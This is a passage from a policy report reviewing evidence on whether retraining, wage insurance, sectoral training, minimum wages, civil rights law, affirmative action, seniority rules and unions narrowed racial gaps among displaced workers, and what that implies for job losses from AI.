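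Whether the retraining worked is disputed. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department compared participants with similar unemployed workers. After four years, participants had almost caught up with the comparison group in employment and earnings, but they had lost so much pay during training that the evaluators put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. The four-year period included the Great Recession, and the evaluation could have missed later gains.

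*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) makes a better comparison, between workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators and workers whose petitions went to strict ones. The Labor Department assigned petitions to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved far more than others. Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80% of petitions and a strict one 50%, and everyone approved enters training. If workers with the lenient investigator earn $15,000 more on average over ten years, the difference must come from the extra 30% who got training, so training raised their earnings by an average of $15,000 / 0.30, or $50,000.

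Hyman found about the same. According to Leibenluft, retrained workers earned $50,000 more over ten years, though they gave up about $10,000 in pay while training. The gains faded only in states where training was short. This method is more convincing because it doesn't compare people who chose retraining with people who didn't. But it measures the effect only for borderline cases, where the choice of investigator mattered.

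Leibenluft's review of the evaluations does not break down effects by race. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), a study of the program's wage insurance, provides some evidence on who was eligible. The table's first two columns cover workers who lost their jobs between about 2009 and 2013 at firms where someone had petitioned for assistance. The Black and white figures include Hispanic people.

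| | Petition approved | Petition denied | All displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 12% | 14% | 13% |
| White | 82% | 77% | 80% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 12% | 18% |

Black workers' share of approved workers was close to their share of all displaced workers. Hispanic workers made up less than half as large a share of approved workers as of displaced workers, although Chinese competition had reduced their employment more than that of white workers. The sample leaves out Texas, New York and many other states, as well as people without steady earnings, so it may understate how many Hispanic workers were eligible. But the shortfall makes sense if many of them lost jobs in construction or local services that depended on a factory, since such losses were hard to link to imports.

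### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. From 2009, people aged 50 or over who qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance could receive half the difference for up to two years, usually up to $10,000 in total. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 job would get $5,000 a year. The new job generally couldn't pay more than $50,000.

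To estimate the effect of wage insurance, Hyman and colleagues compared workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which by itself lowers employment. To remove that effect, they made the same comparison among workers whose petitions the government had denied. Two years after the job loss, employment in the approved group was 8.8 percentage points higher for those just over 50 than for those just under 50. In the denied group, it was 7.7 points lower. The estimated effect of wage insurance is the difference between the two results, 16.5 points.

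Almost half of that estimate therefore depends on the assumption that denied workers are a good guide to the effect of disability benefits. A check at age 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance doesn't change, supports that assumption, because employment fell among approved workers too.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The effect then faded, but by the end of four years eligible workers had earned $18,260 more, a gain of about 27%. They found work about three months sooner and showed no sign of settling for worse jobs. The government recovered more in taxes and unemployment benefits than it spent on the payments.

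The estimates cover all eligible workers, including those who never collected a payment, so they reflect both take-up and the gain per participant. Hyman and colleagues found no significant difference by race, so there is no clear evidence that wage insurance narrowed or widened the gap between eligible Black and white workers. But only about 3,400 of the approved workers were Black, and few of them were close to age 50, so the researchers could have missed a sizable difference in either direction.

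Eligibility rules matter more for the racial gap. A minimum age of 50 excludes young workers, among whom racial gaps in job loss are largest. A deadline for finding work would probably exclude Black workers more often than white workers, because displaced Black workers have usually taken longer to find jobs. Before 2009, a pilot version required people to find a job within 26 weeks, and few received payments. Under the later rules, more than 40% of the eligible workers who found jobs took more than 26 weeks.

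Wage insurance might also work less well on a large scale. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, so their faster job search hardly affected anyone else. If AI displaced millions of office workers at once and they all searched harder for the same openings, some would get jobs that others would have taken.

### Training for specific industries

Some nonprofits train low-income adults for jobs in one industry, such as health care or computing, and work closely with employers there. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomized trials of such programs. Each trial admitted qualified applicants by lottery, so the outcomes of those who lost show what would have happened to the winners without the program.

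| Trial | Main fields | Earnings gain in second year | Latest gain measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Computing, health care, manufacturing, construction | 29% | – |
| WorkAdvance | Computing, health care, manufacturing, transport | 14% | 12% (year 6) |
| Year Up | Computing, business and finance | 39% | 34% (year 5) |
| Project Quest | Health care | Most still in training | 15% (year 11) |

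These gains are among the largest of any American training program. They came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than from more people working. Two years after the WorkAdvance lottery, 45% of the people admitted had their current or most recent job in the field they had applied to train for, compared with 21% of those turned away. Katz and colleagues suggest that the programs also help participants get past employers' prejudice by vouching for them.

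More than 75% of the participants were Black or Hispanic. The review reports earnings effects by program, not by race. But if Black and Hispanic participants benefit about as much as white ones, such programs could narrow racial gaps just by enrolling mostly Black and Hispanic people.

The four trials were too small to narrow racial gaps nationally. They involved only 6,465 people, including those who lost the lottery, while 7.4 million workers lost jobs to closures and layoffs from 2023 to 2025. Suppose an expanded program reached 6% of displaced Black workers and 3% of displaced white workers, and raised participants' earnings by 13%. Average earnings would rise by 0.8% among displaced Black workers and 0.4% among displaced white workers. The gap would barely change, even though the program reached Black workers at twice the rate of white workers and had a large effect on participants.

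Screening makes these programs harder to expand. Applicants typically needed a high school diploma or reading and math skills at a sixth- to tenth-grade level. Some had to pass a drug test, and staff used interviews to help pick out motivated people. The results don't show how the training would affect people who failed the screening. Looser standards would raise enrollment but might lower the average gain. The trials also enrolled mostly low-income people, many of them young, so they offer little evidence of how the training would affect a 50-year-old bookkeeper.

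AI raises another problem, because several of the best results came from training for computing jobs. In WorkAdvance, the provider Per Scholas raised earnings by 31% in the second and third years, and its graduates most often became computer support specialists or network administrators. Another provider, which trained people in pest control and environmental cleanup, had almost no effect. If AI takes over routine technical support, a program that repeated Per Scholas's old courses could train people for jobs that are disappearing.

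Per Scholas has adapted before, moving from computer repair in the early 2000s to a wider range of technical skills a decade later, and it did well in trials of both. The evidence is mixed for training in health care, which may seem a safer choice because much of the work is physical. Project Quest's gains lasted 11 years, but three later health care programs produced no detectable gains within three years. Katz and colleagues note that those three programs added little to the training people would have had anyway and seem to have aimed at lower-paid jobs.

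### Advance notice

Warning workers before a layoff seems to make little difference to whether they find new jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that about 45% of long-tenured workers displaced from 2023 to 2025 had received written notice. The share was 58% when a workplace closed or moved, 42% when an employer abolished the job, and 32% when there was too little work. Within each group, reemployment rates did not differ significantly between workers with and without notice.

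Notice may still help. People with and without it may have differed in other ways, and the reemployment rate doesn't measure how quickly they found work. The bureau doesn't break these results down by race, so they can't show whether Black workers get less notice or benefit less from it.

### Aid to declining places

The government can help the places where workers live instead of helping workers individually. Congress created Empowerment Zones in 1993 to bring jobs to poor neighborhoods, including parts of Detroit, Chicago and Atlanta. Employers in a zone could claim a tax credit of up to $3,000 a year for each worker who also lived there. The economists Matias Busso, Jesse Gregory and Patrick Kline compared the zones with neighborhoods that had applied unsuccessfully or joined later, and found in 2013 that the program had raised local employment and wages.

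Many of these neighborhoods had large Black populations, so the zones could have narrowed racial gaps even if they helped all residents equally. But an average gain for a neighborhood doesn't show which residents got the jobs. The zones also targeted poor places in general, not people who had just lost work.

Places that lost jobs to trade received very little aid. A program for counties hurt by the North American Free Trade Agreement, the 1990s trade deal with Mexico and Canada, got less than $45 million and took over three years to start paying out, according to Leibenluft. Congress created another program for communities in 2009 but repealed it by 2012. Both programs were too small to have had much effect on racial gaps.

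### Adapting these programs to AI

Officials, members of Congress, academics and AI companies have pointed to Trade Adjustment Assistance as a model for helping people who lose work to AI. In March 2026, Leibenluft warned that those who cite the program rarely consider why it failed. Leibenluft proposes funding that matches the scale of the job losses, fast payment without a complicated approval process, and support that lets workers choose their own path. Fast payment should help Black workers in particular, since they tend to have less in savings.

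The most important choice for racial gaps is whether to help only people who lose jobs to AI or everyone who loses a job. Proving the cause was already hard with trade. Investigators could demand a company's confidential records but still struggled to separate the effects of imports from those of automation. An older proposal from The Century Foundation, a think tank, would have the Labor Department keep a list of occupations affected by automation and use it to help decide who qualifies. That would be quicker, but a list based on AI exposure would favor groups that hold more of the exposed jobs.

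The table compares the two approaches. For jobs on the list, it uses Pew's exposure figures (20% of white and 15% of Black workers) and layoff rates of 10% and 12.5%. For displacement of every kind, it uses rates of 10% and 13.4%. Both calculations use the take-up rates for unemployment insurance, 55% and 42%.

| Per 1,000 workers in each group | White | Black | Black relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
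| Lose a job on the AI list | 20 | 19 | 0.94 |
| Join a program for those workers only | 11 | 8 | 0.72 |
| Lose a job for any reason | 100 | 134 | 1.34 |
| Join a program for all displaced workers | 55 | 56 | 1.02 |

The AI-only program would reach 28% fewer Black workers than white workers, though only 6% fewer Black workers than white workers would have lost jobs on the list. The universal program would reach the two groups about equally. Leibenluft also favors making most help universal, arguing that it would be perverse to treat a well-paid worker displaced by AI more generously than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason.

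Another approach is to prevent layoffs. In 2021, Equitable Growth proposed expanding short-time compensation, which lets an employer cut everyone's hours instead of dismissing some workers, while unemployment insurance replaces part of the lost pay. Most of the unemployment gap between Black and white men exists because Black men lose jobs more often, so preventing layoffs could narrow it more than helping people find new jobs faster. But short-time compensation is designed for temporary drops in business. If AI has permanently taken over the work, the program would only postpone the layoffs.

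Raising take-up would help under any of these designs. If the government enrolled displaced workers automatically from employers' layoff reports, it could close much of the gap between Black workers' take-up of 42% and white workers' 55%. In the example, equal take-up of 55% would raise the number of Black workers in the universal program from 56 to 74 per 1,000, compared with 55 for white workers.

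## Did broader labor and civil rights policies narrow the gaps more?

The wage and civil rights laws of the 1960s narrowed racial gaps far more than retraining and benefits for displaced workers have. Black workers earned roughly 59% as much as white workers in 1966 and 76% in 1979, and a single change to the minimum wage may explain more than a fifth of the improvement. But most of the gains came while employers were adding jobs. Steel is a harder test of such policies because the industry opened its better jobs to Black workers just before its mills began to close.

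### A wage floor in new industries

When Congress created the federal minimum wage in 1938, it covered only about 54% of workers. Southern Democrats resisted wider coverage, and the law left out farms and other industries where many Black people worked. In 1966 Congress extended the minimum wage to farms, restaurants, hotels, laundries, schools, hospitals and nursing homes. These industries employed nearly a third of Black workers and about 18% of white workers. From February 1967, employers in these industries had to pay at least $1 an hour. This minimum rose to match the regular federal one by 1971, except on farms, where it took until 1977.

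*Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality* (Derenoncourt and Montialoux, 2021) compares annual earnings in the newly covered industries with those in industries covered since 1938. The two had moved in parallel until 1967, when earnings in the newly covered industries jumped by 5.3% relative to the others. Hourly wage records show almost the same increase. About 16% of workers in the newly covered industries got a raise because of the law, and the raise averaged 34%, which adds 0.16 × 34, or 5.4%, to average pay. Black workers gained about twice as much as white workers because more of them had earned far less than $1 an hour.

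The table shows the gap in average annual earnings among people with jobs.

| | Gap in log points | Black earnings relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 53 | 59% |
| 1967 | 46 | 63% |
| 1968 | 41 | 66% |
| 1979 | 27 | 76% |

Almost half of the narrowing in the racial earnings gap happened in 1967 and 1968. Improvements in Black children's schools were too gradual to explain such a sudden change. Civil rights enforcement doesn't explain it either, because federal officials had little power to punish employers in those years. The new minimum wage fits the timing better. Derenoncourt and Montialoux credit it with more than 20% of the narrowing between 1965 and 1980, or about 5 log points.

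Most of that effect came from within the newly covered industries. Before 1967, employers there paid Black workers 25 log points (22%) less than white workers with similar schooling, experience and hours. Afterwards the difference fell to about zero. The first increase in the minimum wage can't explain the whole fall. If average pay rose by 5.3% and Black workers gained twice as much as white workers, that increase narrowed the gap by only about 5 points. Later increases must have helped, and civil rights enforcement may have too, since federal officials were pressing hospitals and schools to desegregate at the same time.

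### Did the raise cost jobs?

A higher minimum wage could have hurt Black workers if employers had responded by cutting jobs. Derenoncourt and Montialoux found that employment did no worse in states without their own minimum wage laws, where the federal law changed more, than in states that had them. Their margin of error rules out a loss of more than 1.6% of jobs for each 10% rise in average pay, or 2.4% for Black workers. They also found that employment hardly changed in Southern laundries, where 40% of the workers were Black and more than a third of all workers had earned less than the new minimum.

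*The Economic Impact of a High National Minimum Wage*, a working paper by Bailey, Juster and Stuart (2020, revised January 2026), also found only a modest fall in total employment, but significantly larger job losses among Black workers. Derenoncourt and Montialoux argued in reply to an earlier version that the losses among Black men appeared only when counting everyone who had worked at any point in the year, rather than those at work in the survey week. The revision came after that reply, so the question remains open.

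A 10% raise would have increased Black workers' total pay unless it eliminated about 9% or more of their jobs (1.10 × 0.91 ≈ 1). But a gain in total pay can hide the harm to workers who lost their jobs.

Segregation may be one reason the job losses were small. Employers could not easily replace Black laundry workers or farmhands with white ones, because few white people would take those jobs even at the new wage. Today an employer facing a higher minimum wage might buy software or a machine instead, so the effects of the 1967 increase are not a reliable guide to what a large increase would do now.

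Congress also cannot repeat the reform, since the minimum wage now covers nearly all of the industries it once left out. Congress can still raise the minimum, which has been $7.25 since 2009. In 2017 that was worth 27% less than the 1968 minimum. A higher minimum would do little for an office worker's current pay, but it would limit the pay cut for a displaced clerk who ends up working in a restaurant or a nursing home.

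### Civil rights law in the South

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination in employment starting in July 1965. In *The Federal Attack on Labor Market Discrimination*, a review of early research, Brown notes that studies of national trends generally found significant improvement in Black workers' relative position after 1965. But because the law applied nationwide, its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in those years.

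South Carolina's textile mills offer clearer evidence. A 1915 state law barred mills from letting Black and white people work in the same room, and the mills kept almost all of their production jobs for white workers. In *Determining the Impact of Federal Antidiscrimination Policy on the Economic Status of Blacks* (1989), James Heckman and Brook Payner found that the share of Black workers stayed low for half a century, even when wars and booms left the mills short of labor, and then rose steeply from 1965. Scarce labor made it easier for the mills to change in the 1960s, but earlier shortages had not been enough to change their hiring. Many mill owners may even have welcomed a federal order, because it let them hire cheaper workers without being blamed by their white neighbors.

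Derenoncourt and Montialoux point out that one industry in one state can't show how much the law did for the whole country. Donohue and Heckman's *Continuous Versus Episodic Change* looks at timing and finds that between 1920 and 1990, Black workers gained on white workers only in the 1940s and in the decade after the Civil Rights Act. If better schooling or migration from the South had been the main cause, the gains should have been spread more evenly. Migration had also almost stopped by the mid-1960s. Most of the gains after 1964 came in the South, where federal pressure was greatest.

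Timing alone does not show how much of the narrowing the law caused. According to Derenoncourt and Montialoux, Donohue and Heckman attribute about 55% of it to changes in the supply of labor, such as better schooling. They attribute another 10–20% to some low-paid Black workers leaving the labor force when government benefits grew, which raised the average earnings of those who stayed. That leaves 25–35% for civil rights enforcement, the minimum wage and everything else. If the minimum wage accounts for more than 20%, little is left for Title VII. But these estimates come from different methods and periods, so the subtraction is only a reason not to credit the law with the whole improvement.

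The gains seem to have been real for the workers who made them. Freeman, in *Have Black Labor Market Gains Post-1964 Been Permanent or Transitory?*, followed Black workers through the 1970s and found that their advances had not faded as economic growth slowed. But the gains were only relative. Heckman (1989), in *The Impact of Government on the Economic Status of Black Americans*, notes that the gap in inflation-adjusted dollars widened between 1965 and 1981. For example, if white pay rises from $30,000 to $40,000 while Black pay rises from 60% to 65% of white pay, the gap grows from $12,000 to $14,000.

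Title VII is still in force, but the government now enforces it more narrowly. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which an employer's rule hurts one group more and no proof of intent is needed. Hiring software can have this effect by rejecting Black applicants at a higher rate, even if nobody meant it to. Applicants can still sue, though few will know how the software scored other people.

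### Hiring goals for federal contractors

Title VII bars employers from discriminating. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, also required companies with federal contracts to take "affirmative action". Under the rules described in the Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), a contractor with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 had to compare its staff in each group of jobs with the people available to do them. Suppose minority workers held 16 of a company's 200 clerical jobs, or 8%, but made up 15% of the qualified people it could have hired. The company then had to set a goal of at least 15%, or 30 jobs, and take practical steps toward it. The government could cancel the contracts of companies that broke the rules.

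Contractors could usually set one goal for all minority groups together, unless the differences between the groups were substantial. A company with a single goal could meet it by hiring more Hispanic and Asian workers, without hiring any more Black workers.

Even so, Black workers benefited from the affirmative action rules for federal contractors. In *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (2016), Fidan Ana Kurtulus followed more than 100,000 large firms from 1973 to 2003 and found that Black and Native American workers gained the most. Their share of jobs grew more at contractors than at firms without contracts, especially in the 1970s and early 1980s, and much of the increase came within four years of a firm's first contract.

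Conrad Miller estimated in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) that the Black share of a workplace's employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after it came under the rules. The share then kept growing at a similar pace even if the company lost its contracts and no longer had to follow the rules. Miller thinks one reason is that contractors had learned better ways to judge applicants. If employers judge Black applicants less accurately than white ones, as Dicandia assumes in modeling routine work, these methods would keep helping Black applicants after the pressure to hire them ended.

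These findings have two weaknesses. Early studies compared contractors with other firms, and the government may have given contracts to firms that already discriminated less. Following the same firm before and after its first contract deals with most of that problem. The second weakness is harder to fix. Contractors may hire Black workers who would otherwise have worked for firms without contracts, which would make the national gain smaller than the gain at contractors. Those workers would still benefit if the contractors paid them more.

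Critics also argued that the rules would force firms to hire less capable people. Leonard's *Antidiscrimination or Reverse Discrimination* tested this by estimating how productive minority workers were relative to white men in each industry and state. Their relative productivity rose between 1966 and 1977, while the government was pushing firms to hire more of them, and Leonard found no significant evidence that efficiency suffered. However, industry averages could miss losses at individual firms.

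President Trump revoked the order on January 21, 2025, and the Department of Labor abolished the regulations under it, effective October 26, 2026. The department argues that much of the system conflicted with the Constitution and civil rights law, partly because it required no action when groups other than women and minorities were underrepresented. Contractors must still obey Title VII. Since spring 2026, new contracts have included a clause banning discriminatory diversity programs, and a company that violates it can lose its contracts.

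Miller's results suggest that Black employment at former contractors won't fall immediately. But the firms Miller studied left the program while it continued for others, and many could expect to win contracts again. None of them faced penalties for keeping the kinds of programs they had adopted. A firm that stops recruiting at historically Black colleges for fear of losing a contract may not keep the gains Miller observed.

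### Seniority in the steel mills

Seniority decided which steelworkers got better jobs and which were laid off first. In most mills before 1974, it counted only within a department or line of promotion. A Black worker with 20 years at the coke ovens who moved to a rolling mill would start with no seniority there, behind a white worker hired the year before, and would be the first laid off if orders fell. For many Black workers, it was safer not to transfer. The rule could therefore keep departments segregated even after a company had stopped assigning jobs by race.

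Herbert Hill, a former labor secretary of the NAACP, argues that union contracts turned informal discrimination into a binding system. A 1968 study found that Black workers made up 12.3% of laborers but only 3.2% of craftsmen in Pittsburgh's mills. Hill took part in the legal fight, but some of the evidence comes from the union side. In 1964 the United Steelworkers surveyed mills in Youngstown, Ohio, and concluded in a confidential report that white workers had much better chances of advancement than Black workers with the same seniority and schooling.

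Black workers at U.S. Steel's mills near Birmingham, Alabama, sued in 1966. In August 1973 a federal judge ordered the company and three union locals to pay 61 of them $200,000, or about $3,300 each. According to Time magazine, a similar ruling across the industry could have cost companies and the union many millions of dollars. The companies and the union had already asked Treasury Secretary George Shultz for help drafting a settlement.

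Nine steelmakers and the union signed two consent decrees in April 1974. The companies agreed to pay about $31 million in back pay, to count seniority across the whole plant and to open more craft jobs and apprenticeships to minority workers and women. According to *Consent Decree I*, the government based its complaint on both the contractor order and Title VII. The companies therefore risked losing federal contracts as well as paying damages.

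Some Black steelworkers opposed the deal and, in LDF's *United States v. Allegheny Ludlum Industries Inc. Brief for Intervenors-Appellants*, asked an appeals court to set the decrees aside as unlawful. One issue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Allegheny-Ludlum Industries*, was whether government agencies could settle claims against an entire industry by promising not to bring further cases. The court upheld the decrees, which stayed in force until November 1989.

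The coke-oven worker could now take his 20 years of seniority with him. Training also changed. Alexander (1983), a union member at U.S. Steel's South Works in Chicago, reports in *The End of Affirmative Action?* that white men held 73% of the plant's skilled craft jobs, while minority workers and women made up 46% of its apprentices. If the apprentices had finished their training and stayed, minority workers and women would have held a much larger share of the craft jobs within a generation.

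Plant-wide seniority protected white workers too. Len Shindel, a former steelworker at Sparrows Point in Baltimore, recalled that many white workers at first saw the new rule as a punishment. When new technology began to eliminate jobs throughout the plant, they used their seniority to transfer to other departments and move up there. Shindel's account appears in *From Steel Fundamentalism to the Politics of Representation*, an essay on the historian Judith Stein.

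### A larger share of fewer jobs

Youngstown Sheet and Tube, one of the nine companies, announced the end of most work at its largest mill in September 1977, less than three and a half years after signing. Stein's figures for the industry's electrical trades show how this and other closures affected the gains. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | 1974 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of electricians | 5.30% | 8.39% |
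| Black electricians | 718 | 431 |
| All electricians | about 13,500 | about 5,100 |

The Black share of electricians rose by more than half, yet 40% of Black electricians' jobs disappeared. If the share had stayed at 5.30%, only about 270 Black electricians would have been left in 1988. The larger share added about 160 jobs, while the trade's decline eliminated about 450. The decrees may not account for all 160, since some Black workers would probably have entered the trade without them.

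Stein thought such numbers made the conflict over affirmative action look like a quarrel over small differences, and blamed the government for treating race separately from the decline of the industry. Hill accused Stein of playing down the union's part in segregation. Hill has the stronger explanation of how Black workers came to hold the worst jobs, given the court records and the union's own survey. But Stein's point about the 1980s still holds, because by then dividing steel jobs more fairly could not make up for the loss of most of them.

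The closures also changed the rules for the workers who remained. In the early 1980s U.S. Steel refused to build a new rail mill at South Works unless the union local let it combine jobs, and the final agreement allowed the company to choose from some 6,000 candidates across the plant. Under the old contract, workers from one of the plant's existing mill units, where about half of the operating technicians were minority workers, would have had first claim to the new jobs. Alexander expected management to prefer people who already had maintenance skills, most of them white men, because they would need less training.

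Letting everyone in the plant apply for jobs had helped Black workers in 1974, when the applicants with the longest service got them. The same policy threatened Black workers in 1983, because selection was to be based on skill and they had only recently gained access to the training. Nobody found out whether Alexander was right, because U.S. Steel canceled the rail mill and later closed South Works, in 1992.

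Gains made inside an industry are more likely to survive its decline if workers can take them elsewhere. An electrician's training is useful to other employers, but seniority does not carry over to a new job. Black workers are underrepresented in computing, and gains there could also be lost. If AI reduces the number of programmers, a successful effort to train and hire more Black programmers could raise their share of the occupation even as the number of Black programmers falls.

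### Unions and the racial wage gap

The steelworkers' union raised its Black members' pay but also helped keep them out of the best jobs. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), by Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Suresh Naidu, examines the wider effect of unions using surveys that go back to 1936. When unions were strongest, in the middle of the century, union households were less educated and less white than others. Throughout the period studied, they had incomes 10 to 20 log points higher than similar nonunion households. Unions thus raised incomes most in groups that would otherwise have earned less.

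That advantage has largely gone. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *African American workers are hurt more by the decline* compares the shares of workers who belonged to a union or had a union contract:

| | 1983 | 2015 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black workers | 31.7% | 14.2% | 55% |
| White workers | 22.2% | 12.5% | 44% |
| Difference | 9.5 points | 1.7 points | |

In figures from Lazonick and colleagues, union membership fell at about the same rate among Black and white men until the early 1990s. The faster decline in Black membership seems to have come later, when Black workers were also leaving manufacturing faster than white workers.

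In 1983, Black workers' lead of 9.5 percentage points in union coverage, with a union premium of 10 to 20 log points, would have raised average Black pay by 1 to 2 log points relative to white pay. By 2015 the lead was worth no more than about 0.3 log points. Its decline therefore widened the racial pay gap by roughly 1 log point, a small amount compared with the gap of about 20 log points among men with the same education. The full effect was probably larger, because this estimate omits nonunion firms that matched union wages to keep unions out.

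Unions have since lost ground in government, where many Black members work. In March 2025 President Trump ordered an end to collective bargaining at many federal agencies. A union contract could require an employer to give office workers notice, retrain them or apply a seniority rule before replacing any of them with AI. Few of the private firms likely to replace office workers this way have union contracts.

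### When employers run short of workers

Stephanie Aaronson, Mary Daly, William Wascher and David Wilcox showed in *Okun Revisited* (2019) that the Black unemployment rate falls by more percentage points than the white rate when the economy improves, and rises by more when it weakens. They also found some evidence that a boom helps disadvantaged groups slightly more once the labor market is already strong, and that part of the benefit lasts for Black workers.

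The gap in percentage points can narrow without employers treating people more equally. If Black unemployment is always twice the white rate, a boom that lowers Black unemployment from 8% to 6% and white unemployment from 4% to 3% narrows the gap from 4 points to 3. The ratio stays the same, and the old gap returns in the next recession. The latest boom followed this pattern. Black unemployment reached a low in 2023 and had risen sharply by late 2025.

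The same cycle happened on a larger scale during the Second World War. Factories badly needed labor, President Roosevelt's Fair Employment Practices Committee pressed them to hire Black workers, and many did. Much of this progress disappeared when the war ended, as Lazonick and colleagues describe in an earlier paper.

The policies of the 1960s may have worked only because the economy was booming. The sociologist Bart Landry, whom Lazonick and colleagues cite, argued that the new Black middle class needed both prosperity and the civil rights movement, which coincided only in that decade. The decades before and after support his argument. Donohue and Heckman found no relative Black gains in the prosperous 1950s. In the 1980s the civil rights laws were in place, but factories were closing and Black men lost ground. A few decades can't settle the matter, but civil rights enforcement alone looks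 like weak protection against a large fall in demand for a group's work.

Low unemployment depends heavily on the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In 2020 it announced it would respond to shortfalls in employment and would not raise interest rates merely because unemployment was low. It dropped the word "shortfalls" in August 2025 after several years of high inflation, though it still says high employment need not threaten stable prices. Interest rates are also a poor tool if AI causes the job losses. Lower rates can bring back customers, but a firm that has already automated its office may meet the new demand without hiring clerks.

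### Government as an employer

Government jobs gave many Black workers a way into the middle class that did not depend on factories. Lazonick and colleagues describe how public employment grew in the 1960s and 1970s, along with government-funded community programs in cities where many Black people lived. Affirmative action helped open these jobs to Black workers. Tax cuts and tighter budgets later reduced these opportunities while industrial jobs were disappearing.

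Government work narrowed the racial gap in job loss by about half a percentage point in the 1980s and early 1990s, but it now narrows the gap by only about 0.2 points. Black workers are now only 3.6 percentage points more likely than white workers to have government jobs, and public employees' three-year risk of job loss is roughly 6.5 points lower than private employees' (0.036 × 6.5 ≈ 0.2). To restore the earlier effect through hiring alone, governments would have to more than double that 3.6-point difference.

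A government can create new public jobs when private employers are cutting back, which is an advantage over most of the policies above. It can also choose work that AI does badly, such as home care or repairs to public buildings. But these jobs are expensive, and they last only as long as voters and officials are willing to pay for them, as the federal cuts of 2025 showed.
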